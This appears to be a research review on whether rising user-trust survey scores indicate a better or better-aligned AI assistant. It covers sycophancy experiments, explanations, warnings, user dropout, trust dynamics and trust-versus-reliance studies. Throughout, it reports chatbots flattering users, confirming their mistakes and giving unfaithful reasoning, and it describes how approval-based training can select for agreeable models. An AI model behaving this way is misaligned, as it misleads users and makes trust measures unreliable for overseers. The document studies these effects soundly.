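In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), twenty-four students with basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the ordinary chatbot. They achieved 5% (not reliably different from zero) with the sycophantic one, because that chatbot tended to confirm their mistaken ideas about what was wrong.

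The students' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly on helpfulness or on the statement "I can rely on the chatbot." In interviews, only seven could describe a difference related to sycophancy, and twelve had noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, thinking they had asked bad questions. With 24 people, the study could detect a difference in ratings only if it was at least moderately large, but the difference in results was large enough to detect.

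Other questions worked better than the one about reliability. The students rated the ordinary chatbot significantly higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they thought they had improved the program more when they used it. The company might learn more by asking users whether the assistant ever proposed something they hadn't thought of.

Tone also affects whether people notice flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. It either took their side or kept giving both sides, and either praised them or spoke neutrally. Participants rated its authenticity on a 7-point scale. The chatbot that praised people seemed less authentic when it also took their side (3.55) than when it stayed balanced (4.03). The neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed (4.09) than when it stayed balanced (3.71).

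People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. This is only indirect evidence of an effect on trust, since people who trust a chatbot for other reasons may find it more authentic. Still, the comments show how agreement can seem more authentic without praise. One participant whose neutral-sounding chatbot had agreed with him thought it agreed because he was "making good points". Another, whose chatbot had agreed with him and praised him, called it "VERY disingenuous".

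The first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern. They wrote each reply in two styles, one neutral and one like a close friend's, and approval raised moral trust by 0.57 points less in the friendly style. If the 0.61 in the table refers to the neutral style, as seems likely, approval hardly raised moral trust in the friendly one. The 0.57-point difference was only just significant, and style had no significant effect on performance trust.

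Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, varied the amount of validation more finely. About 1,000 people read replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to effusive. Trust rose with validation up to a point, then fell. If this holds for commercial assistants, an update that reduces flattery could raise or lower trust, depending on how flattering the assistant was before. Even a company that knew a change in sycophancy had caused a rise in trust would then be unable to tell from the rise whether sycophancy had increased or decreased.

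People can judge sycophancy quite well when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32), so a random user of a highly sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of another chatbot about 95% of the time. Yet the correlations of trust with sycophancy and its components ranged from −0.34 to 0.25, so some kinds of sycophancy apparently went with lower trust and others with higher. The chatbots in that study differed a great deal, and Bo and colleagues' experiment with students suggests that people miss subtler cases. Even so, a direct question about flattery seems a useful addition to a trust survey, because if trust and perceived flattery rose together, the company would have a reason to doubt its improvement.

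### Explanations, sources and confident wording

Designers often add explanations to AI systems to increase trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that do not generate text. They found a statistically significant positive correlation between explainability and trust, which they call moderate, and concluded that explanations contribute to trust but aren't its main source.

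A company can't tell from the correlation whether explanations raise trust because people learn something from them. Systems that are easier to explain may also be better in other ways, and an explanation might reassure people just by being there. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, summarise earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones.

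Language models can also write out the steps by which they supposedly reached an answer, but Atf and Lewis cite work by Turpin and colleagues showing that these steps may not be the real reasons for the answer. For someone interested in alignment, a fluent but inaccurate account is worse than no explanation, because it could raise users' trust while making it harder for them to see what the assistant is doing.

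The evidence on sources and confident wording is weaker. In Ayoub and colleagues' study, the effect of adding sources and evidence was uncertain. Carro describes an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which confidently stated wrong answers severely damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. Confident wording is thus a risky way to gain trust when users discover the errors, but the experiment provides little evidence about the many errors they never discover.

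Defenders of these features can reply that explanations and stated uncertainty sometimes carry real information, in which case the extra trust is deserved. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and says it is unsure about 20 of them. If it gets 76 of the 80 confident answers right and 10 of the 20 unsure ones, a user who checks only the unsure answers will catch 10 of its 14 mistakes. If another assistant also gets 86 right but expresses doubt about 20 answers at random, it will be right about 86% of the time whether it sounds confident or not, so checking the unsure answers will catch only about a fifth of its mistakes.

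An assistant that expresses doubt at random might seem as modest as one whose doubts are informative and earn the same trust, although only the second deserves it. Research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues suggests that stating uncertainty can help people calibrate their trust and reduce over-reliance. To find out whether trust scores respond to the information or only to the modest tone, researchers would have to compare informative doubts with random ones. Explanations need a similar test, against empty ones that only restate the answer.

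### Labels and warnings

What people believe about a system also affects their trust ratings, even when the system is the same. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that the author was human. This raised performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09, a larger effect on moral trust than sycophancy had in any of the three experiments. Being told the author was human did not change how much the reply influenced people's view of the conflict, so lower trust in the AI did not protect participants from its flattery.

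A company's reputation may have a similar effect. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a tool that displayed their carbon footprint. Detailed explanations of how the tool calculated its results had little effect on their trust. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers rather than a business had made it.

Warnings can lower trust without any change to the system. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either the usual brief disclaimer that AI can make mistakes or a series of cards describing particular risks of language models. Everyone then saw the same five conversations about health. The cards lowered trust in language models for health information (d = −0.45). With an effect of that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw only the disclaimer would report more trust about 62% of the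 time. Cards specifically about health lowered trust further.

This effect is larger than the company's rise in trust and in the opposite direction. A company that added such cards along with an update could see trust fall even if the update had improved the assistant. The result fits Smith and colleagues' finding that warnings about a chatbot's hidden aim sharply lowered ratings of its intentions.

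The cards contained real information, so the lower trust may have been better calibrated. Among participants who saw only the brief disclaimer, those who understood language models less trusted them more. The cards lowered trust most among people with less knowledge of AI, which suggests that they corrected excessive trust. But the cards did not make participants more confident overall about when to rely on AI, and the study did not test whether participants could distinguish good advice from bad. The cards may have made them warier of AI advice in general, whether good or bad.

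### Agreement with the user's values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreeing with what a person wants to do from talking in terms of what they care about. They measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on the competing value. Another gave reasons based on the person's own priority but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

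When participants chose which advisor to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, about 8 to 10 percentage points more often than either of the others. This counts against the idea that people always want an AI system to endorse their decision. It may also help explain why an assistant that openly takes the user's side can lose trust. The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks, and no advisor was consistently the favourite there.

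Park and colleagues measured choices, so their results apply to trust scores only by analogy. But they used a language model to write the replies, and it could justify either option by either value. Someone who valued friendship could read that going to the party was an act of care, or that preparing well for work would help them support their friends later. An appeal to the user's values is therefore easy to produce and is little evidence that the recommendation is good. If an update taught an assistant to make such appeals more often, users might well feel that it shared their values and rate its integrity higher, even though its goals had not changed.

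### Training for approval

Training on approval can build these effects into a product even if no developer intends them. Naveed and Fain cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

Commercial models often agree with users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. In 2,000 disputes where the Reddit forum had found the narrator to be in the wrong, the models sided with the narrator 51% of the time. Naveed and Fain's default persona had no instruction to flatter anyone. Excluding ties, it still gave more positive feedback on a piece of work in 95% of comparisons after the user said they really liked the work. The figure for the objective persona was 65%.

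Training on approval is a likely cause, although neither study examined how the models were made. It would also explain why Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas earned no more trust than the default. If training has already gained most of the trust that agreement can bring, further flattery would add little.

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic, as Wei and colleagues, cited by Carro, did with specially constructed examples. If users reacted to such a model as they did to the objective persona, its trust rating would drop by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. A company that released only updates that raised trust scores would therefore reject it. Over many updates, that policy would select for agreeable models even if nobody at the company wanted them, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

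The drop in trust may be avoidable. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective persona's independence or only the way it expressed disagreement. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people rated the chatbot that praised them while giving both sides about as authentic as the neutral one that agreed with them (4.03 and 4.09). A model that stands firm politely might keep most of its users' trust. To test this, researchers would need to vary firmness and warmth separately, in conversations where users can be wrong about something that matters to them.

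## Studies of trust over repeated use

Trust ratings can rise even when nobody has changed the system, its tone or its label. The company presumably ran its second survey some months after its first, when many users had more experience with the assistant. They may have learned that it was good or just got used to it. Some users who distrusted it may also have stopped using it and so been missing from the second survey. Any of these could have contributed to the rise from 4.8 to 5.2, with or without the update.

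### Three explanations for the same curve

When people learn that a system is good, their average trust rating tends to rise quickly and then level off, because new users learn more from each success than experienced users do. Habit can produce the same curve, since an unfamiliar assistant may feel slightly risky and that feeling wears off with use even if the answers are mediocre. The curve can also appear if the most distrustful users leave early and the rest have little reason to leave.

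Habit in this sense resembles the mere-exposure effect. In 1968, Robert Zajonc reported that people liked nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces more if they had seen them more often, although they had learned nothing else about them. Liking could easily influence trust ratings, even though it isn't the same as trust, and one TIAS item is about familiarity itself.

A company can't tell the three explanations apart from the average score, but it could do so with other data.

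| Data | Learning that the system is good | Habit | Loss of distrustful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people's first and latest ratings | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Ratings from people who noticed many errors | Rise less, or fall | Rise about as much as other people's | No change |
| First ratings from people who later left | About average | About average | Below average |

Learning and habit are the hardest to separate, because the company would have to know what went wrong for each user. Its logs might record crashed tasks and complaints, but not errors nobody caught. Even a rise in trust that comes entirely from learning may be unrelated to the update, since people can keep learning about a system that stays the same.

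### When distrustful users leave

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 40 rate their trust at 3 and 60 rate it at 6. The mean is 4.8. If half of the low scorers leave, the mean among the remaining 80 is (20 × 3 + 60 × 6) / 80, or 5.25, though nobody has changed their rating. The departure of 18 of the 40 low scorers would be enough to produce the company's whole rise to 5.2.

More generally, let *x* be a user's first rating, and let *s* be 1 if the user stays and 0 if not. The difference between the mean first rating of those who stay and that of all users is

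$$\bar{x}_{\text{stay}} - \bar{x} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, x)}{\bar{s}}$$

where Cov(*s*, *x*) is the covariance between staying and trusting, and *s̄* is the share of users who stay. In the example, that is 0.36 / 0.8, or 0.45. A company can lose most of its users without any effect on the mean if leaving is unrelated to trust, but a modest loss matters if the distrustful are likelier to go.

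Comparing each person's latest rating with their own first one removes this effect. The 80 people who stayed had a mean of 5.25 from the start, so their change is zero. But the comparison leaves out anyone who lost trust and then quit. Suppose instead that ten of the 60 satisfied users discover a serious fault, drop their ratings from 6 to 1 and leave before the next survey. The mean for all 100 people would be 4.3, but the survey would include only the remaining 90, whose mean is 4.67 and whose individual ratings haven't changed.

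Surveys of former users are valuable, but many of those users won't reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of well-being rather than trust, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so a survey of only current users would have missed about a quarter of the people who replied. The researchers adjusted the results with a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to return, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about why people dropped out.

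User loss can also affect one-off surveys. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT frequently trusted it more than infrequent users did, while general familiarity with language models had no significant effect. Frequent use may build trust, but students who distrust ChatGPT presumably also use it less.

### Systems that become more or less accurate

Older research on automation fits the learning explanation fairly well. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, cite a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust rose steadily while people worked with a mostly efficient system, dropped when faults occurred and recovered shortly afterwards. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* reports a similar pattern in people's ratings of their trust in the signals that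 automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after people had seen the signals work faultlessly, although the signals themselves had not improved, and fell to 4.04 after malfunctions.

Rittenberg and colleagues tested what happens when the system itself gets better or worse. Participants decided whether each image contained more blue or more orange, with the colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image appeared. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy changed every 50 trials. Participants knew that it might vary, but they never learned whether they or the aid had been right. Every ten trials, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

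In the first experiment, 45 people used an aid whose accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. Their trust rose slightly at first and then fell. The other 53 used an aid that improved from 50% to 100%. Their trust also fell, although they did better at the task as the aid improved. In the second experiment, the aid started at 70%, rose to 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. Trust among its 49 users rose for four blocks and then levelled off.

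Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people who begin with a very poor aid may dismiss it permanently. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the first block, in which people trusted the 70% aid less than the other group trusted the 50% aid. The researchers also recruited the 70% group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Two follow-up experiments used the same colour task and the same changes in accuracy. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people answered before they saw the recommendation and then decided whether to switch. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), people saw the correct answer after every trial.

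| Experiment | People | Aid's accuracy | Correct answers shown | Trust over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first | 53 | 50% to 100% | No | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first | 45 | 100% to 50% | No | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second | 49 | 70% to 100% | No | Rose, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 40 | 50% to 100% | No | No significant change |
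| Holland and colleagues | 40 | 100% to 50% | No | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | 80 in two groups | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | Yes | No significant change in either group |

Trust rose overall in one of the four groups whose aid improved and in none of the three whose aid got worse. A rise is therefore some evidence of improvement, though seven groups are too few to estimate how strong that evidence is. A lack of increase is very weak evidence against improvement, because trust did not rise in three of the four groups whose aid improved.

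One reason trust followed accuracy so poorly may be that participants without feedback could only compare the aid's answer with their own impression. If the aid is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose a person is right 65% of the time. As an aid's accuracy improves from 50% to 100%, its agreement with that person rises only from 50% to 65%, so a perfect aid still seems wrong about a third of the time. An aid that just repeated the person's answers would seem perfect, which may help explain why sycophancy can earn trust. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%, so the improvement is much easier to notice. If confidence went with skill, this fits Rittenberg and colleagues' finding that trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when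 people were more confident in their own ability.

But poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, because Holland and Neyedli's participants saw the right answer 300 times and their trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. Instead, the group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had declined to being right only half the time. If users of AI assistants behave the same way, an assistant's trust score may partly reflect how good it was when they first tried it.

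### How people revise their trust

Research on trust dynamics examines how each success or failure changes a person's trust. According to Rittenberg and colleagues, studies commonly find that failures lower trust faster than successes restore it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang and colleagues proposed that these changes are also affected by outcome bias (judging a recommendation by how things turned out) and the contrast effect (judging it by comparison with something else). *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarises research by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, which found that the timing of errors also affects trust.

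In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), Guo and Yang treated trust as an estimate that people update with experience. A simple version of the idea works like a running tally:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a + w_s S}{a + b + w_s S + w_f F}$$

Here *S* and *F* are the numbers of successes and failures so far, *a* and *b* represent the person's initial opinion, and *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>f</sub> are the weights of a success and a failure. As successes and failures accumulate, each new one changes trust less, so trust stabilizes.

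Suppose someone starts with a trust of 0.7 (*a* = 7, *b* = 3) and counts each failure twice. With an aid that improves from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, trust drops to 0.38 after the first block, then rises to 0.60 by the end. If the person instead counts agreement with their own answers as success, and is right 65% of the time, trust drops to 0.38 and ends at only 0.41. The second result is closer to Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, though the participants' trust declined more gradually.

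People differ in how closely their trust follows a robot's performance. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the robot's performance, and their trust stabilized over time. "Oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Bhat and colleagues found the same types in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), where disbelievers also had lower expectations of automation than the other two types.

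These types make it a bigger problem when users leave. A disbeliever's low rating may reflect the disbeliever more than the system, and the average rises if disbelievers leave, however good or bad the system is. In a later experiment from Yang's laboratory, in which 130 people worked with an imperfect threat detector, disbelievers were also the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly. A company that loses its disbelievers may therefore lose some of the users most likely to catch an error.

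### Chatbot users over turns and weeks

The clearest rise in trust in an unchanged chatbot comes from a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them with the task. Trust rose an average of 0.111 points per turn. At that rate, it would take fewer than four turns to match the company's rise of 0.4 points, without any update to the model. People's confidence that they could write the essay on their own fell by 0.115 points per turn.

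Most participants' trust hardly changed. Trust ended at least two points higher for 15.6% of participants and at least two points lower for 1%. Those with large increases started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for those whose trust stayed stable. This difference is partly a result of the scale, because nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can go up by two points, but it may also reflect sceptics learning that the model was useful.

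Comparing ratings from before and after use can mislead if the questions differ. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that interacting with a chatbot increased trust by 0.28 points. But the first score measured trust in automation generally and the second measured trust in that chatbot, so participants may have trusted the chatbot more than automation in general from the start.

Trust does not rise consistently with longer use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students reported more trust after first using an assistant in a lecture, and 16.9% reported less. After a longer project, 40% of those whose trust had risen said it had fallen again. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot for six weeks, with a weekly survey that included a short form of the Multi-Dimensional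 Measure of Trust. Opinions of the chatbot improved modestly over time, but 18 participants dropped out, which may explain some of the improvement.

The best test of mere exposure to AI measured liking and helpfulness, not trust. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered one language model's internal activations to create versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and each participant kept the same version. Because 89% of participants completed the study, dropout can explain little of the result.

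On a 100-point scale, ratings of how engaging the chatbot was rose by 0.19 points per session for the cold versions but fell by 0.17 for the warm ones. Over 20 sessions, the cold versions' gain would be about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, or half of the company's rise. Helpfulness ratings, which seem closer to trust in a system's competence, remained stable for both. If exposure alone made people like a chatbot, ratings should have risen for every version, so these results count against familiarity as a general explanation for rising trust scores, at least over a month.

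Attachment changed differently. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations increased by 1.9 points per week, while their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7. Kirk and colleagues estimate that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire has a subscale for personal attachment, so a score that includes it could rise among such users even as their opinion of the chatbot got worse. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, found that participants in every experimental group felt closer to the chatbot and shared more personal information over the sessions.

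Ratings may also drift towards opinions users already hold. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of the chatbot had begun to converge on their perceptions of their own companions. If trust behaves similarly, a user's rating of a new assistant could rise because they trust the one they used before.

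A company can allow for such drifts by leaving a randomly chosen group of users on the old version. Suppose that over three months, trust rises from 4.8 to 5.2 among people who get the update and from 4.8 to 5.1 among people who don't. The update accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4-point rise. The company would have to survey everyone who started in each group, including those who left, or an update that drove distrustful users away would look like an improvement. It should also wait before measuring, because early effects can shrink. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

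## Studies that compare stated trust with behaviour

A company that doubts its trust survey could check whether users who report more trust also follow the assistant's advice more often. If they do, the scores at least predict something outside the questionnaire. But trust scores predict actual behaviour much less well than they predict the stated intentions that McGrath and colleagues measured.

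### The average correlation

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments on automation that measured both trust and reliance, and called the average correlation between the two "quite low". Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives the method and the individual figures.

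Patton searched Google Scholar and the main journals and conference proceedings on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Patton included only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance through actions, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its recommendation. Ten papers supplied 25 correlations, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton reports a weighted mean of 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15² ≈ 0.02). At that correlation, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would also rely more on the automation only about 55% of the time.

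The discussion in the same chapter gives the mean as 0.13, but the individual figures support the higher value. Their unweighted average is 0.145, or 0.16 when weighted by number of participants.

The 25 correlations behind that average vary widely, and eight are negative. The highest, 0.71, comes from an experiment with six people, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. One paper, by Chien and colleagues, accounts for half of the total weight and apparently counts the same people more than once. Without it, the weighted mean falls to 0.10. Patton also points out that another paper reported the value of a significant correlation but not that of a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the data suggests a strong relationship.

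### Comparing people and comparing systems

A low correlation between stated trust and reliance across users doesn't show whether trust scores can be used to compare two versions of an assistant. Suppose every user rated the new version one point higher and followed a tenth more of its advice. Trust and reliance would both have risen, but the correlation across users of either version could still be zero, because users' positions relative to one another would not have changed.

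Patton and Wickens ran experiments that varied how accurate the automation was. People trusted more accurate automation more and relied on it more, but the effect on trust was larger. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, explain that the effect size for trust was more than twice the effect size for reliance. If an improvement in accuracy raised trust by 0.8 standard deviations, for example, it would typically raise reliance by less than 0.4. A randomly chosen user of the better system would then report more trust than a randomly chosen user of the worse one about 71% of the time, but would show more reliance at most 61% of the time.

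An effect size depends on how much people differ from one another, so "twice as fast" does not mean twice as many points or percentage points. Reliance may vary more between people for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

People can also have good reason to change their reliance less than their trust. Someone who is right 70% of the time and can't tell which pieces of advice are wrong does best by always following an aid that is right 80% of the time. If the aid improves to 95%, their trust should rise, but they have no reason to change their behaviour.

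In these experiments, asking people how much they trusted a system was a more sensitive way to detect a better one than watching how much they used it. But the systems differed in accuracy, so the evidence is about competence rather than alignment.

### A questionnaire built to predict reliance

Researchers have also tried to write questions that predict behaviour better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire about a particular piece of health advice, with five items on trust and five on distrust. A language model drafted 60 items, and the researchers reduced them to ten using software and a panel of experts. One of the ten is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice."

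In a test of the scale, 385 people in the United Kingdom read a description of a patient's symptoms and decided whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or look after themselves. They then read advice from an AI model, decided again and filled in the TAIGHA, the TIAS and a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology. The advice matched the first decision of 239 participants, so only the other 146 could show reliance by switching.

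The table shows how trust scores correlated with switching. The last column gives the chance that a random person who switched had a higher score than a random person who didn't, assuming about half of people switched.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% interval | Chance that the person who switched had the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 70% |
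| TIAS | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 64% |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 | 54% |

Both questionnaires about the AI were more predictive than the average in Patton's review, while the general tendency to trust technology hardly predicted switching. The TAIGHA seems to have predicted it better than the TIAS, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance in a rough test.

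Participants rated their trust after deciding whether to switch, which may have made their ratings match their behaviour more closely, because somebody who has just followed a piece of advice will probably want to say that they feel comfortable following it. This effect could be larger for the TAIGHA than for the TIAS, since several TAIGHA items mention following or relying on the advice.

The new scale also has a drawback for alignment research, because none of its ten items is about honesty or intent. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully say whether a health adviser "behaves in an underhanded manner", an item on the TIAS. They may well be right about what patients can judge, but a questionnaire that predicts reliance better can still be less informative about the system's aims.

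### Other recent experiments

Trust was somewhat more strongly related to reliance in a fact-checking experiment. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the system had judged correctly. For each claim, they either used the verdict or called for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Their trust scores, collected at the end, correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the system's verdicts.

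The same paper reports that trust and use were negatively correlated (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35) within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. An overall correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlations within groups, but only if the groups differ greatly, for instance if one trusted the system much more and also used it much more. These groups were similar, with average trust ranging from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the verdicts from 52% to 58%. The overall correlation would therefore have to be close to the average of the three, −0.29.

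The positive and negative figures therefore can't all be right, and Warren and colleagues don't explain the conflict. The −0.29 may be a labelling mistake, since it is also the correlation they report between trust and people's use of the evidence behind each verdict. The positive figure is more plausible because it agrees with a regression in the same paper. Even so, four of the ten trust items are about willingness to depend on the system or act on its information, so part of the 0.425 may only show that people described their own behaviour consistently.

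Pharmer and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.45, from a simulated navigation task. Seventy-two students steered a ship past another vessel with an aid whose advice on which way to turn was correct 87.5% of the time. Patton's review already includes this result from an earlier publication, so it is not independent support.

Another large experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker relationship. The 300 participants predicted which of 15 university students would drop out, with help from an AI system that was right about 11. They never learned whether they or the system had been right. Their stated trust correlated only weakly with how much they relied on the system, and the researchers conclude that trust and reliance are separate and need separate measures.

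*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports the most negative result. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials on a flight simulator, managing four tasks at once. They could hand any task over to automation, which was 70% accurate in some trials and 90% accurate in others. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their TIAS scores after each trial predicted how much they used the automation.

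Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict aviators' use of automation. Their data are too limited to support this conclusion without other evidence. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.15 less than 10% of the time. Repeated trials help a little, but the experiment still can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

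The aviators' behaviour did not reflect the automation's quality either. They used it about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate, perhaps because five minutes was too short to notice the difference. If the company had compared the two systems by how much the aviators used them, it would have concluded that the systems were equally good.

### Why people use systems they don't trust

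People's behaviour depends on other things besides trust, including confidence in their own ability. Patton describes research from the 1990s by Lee and Moray and by Riley which suggested that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task. On a 7-point scale, an expert translator might trust a translation app at 5 and their own skill at 7, and so work by hand. A tourist who trusts the same app at 3 and their own skill at 1 will use it for every menu, relying on it more than the translator does despite trusting it less.

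Patton's own experiments support this account. In a simulated warehouse and in a task where people had to pick out hostile ships, those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. A survey that also asked users how well they could do the task without the assistant would therefore explain more of their behaviour than a trust scale alone. Some of Jones and colleagues' participants may have followed an advisor with a bad record because they felt very unsure of their own answers.

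The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a heavier workload. The task made an even more visible difference. Without any prompt, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. Each aviator gave one set of TIAS ratings per trial, so no single trust score could have predicted both choices.

A harder task can increase people's reliance on an aid while reducing their trust in it. People are less able to manage on their own, which gives them a reason to rely on the aid. But the aid also tends to make more mistakes, and people who notice these may trust it less. Pharmer and colleagues tested which effect was stronger in a second version of the ship task, with 56 students. The aid's advice on turning was always right on easy problems and wrong on 41% of the hardest ones. The researchers had expected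 students to rely on the aid more as problems got harder, but the share of advice that students followed fell from 81% to 64%. In Patton's review, the few studies that varied workload gave mixed results, probably because the stronger effect can vary by task.

People can rely heavily on a system they barely trust when the alternatives take effort or aren't available. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about getting help with coursework. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI systems heavily even though they expected them to make mistakes. One student called AI terrible at maths but said it was "my only option" at two in the morning.

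Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and Pal and colleagues didn't use a trust scale. Still, the students' reasons are plausible and apply to many products. If a company moved its assistant to the front page or closed its telephone helpline, people would use the assistant more whether or not they trusted it. Rising use would then be even weaker evidence of alignment than a rising trust score.

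### How much of the gap is noise

The best defence of the questionnaires is that behaviour is hard to measure. Kopka and colleagues recorded one yes-or-no choice per person, about one set of symptoms. That choice depends on the person's trust, but also on the symptoms, their first guess and how carefully they were reading. This random variation makes any observed correlation smaller than the true one.

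A standard formula, the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_T \, \rho_B}}$$

Here ρ<sub>T</sub> and ρ<sub>B</sub> are the reliabilities of the trust score and the behavioural measure, meaning the share of the variation between people that is not random error. Researchers often estimate a questionnaire's reliability with alpha, which was 0.94 for the TAIGHA trust items. The reliability of the behavioural measure is unknown. If it were 0.50, the square root of ρ<sub>T</sub>ρ<sub>B</sub> would be about 0.69, so Patton's 0.15 would become 0.22 and the TAIGHA's 0.35 would become 0.51.

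These results depend heavily on the assumed figure, as the next table shows. It uses 0.94 for the trust scores throughout.

| Assumed reliability of the behavioural measure | Corrected value of 0.15 | Corrected value of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
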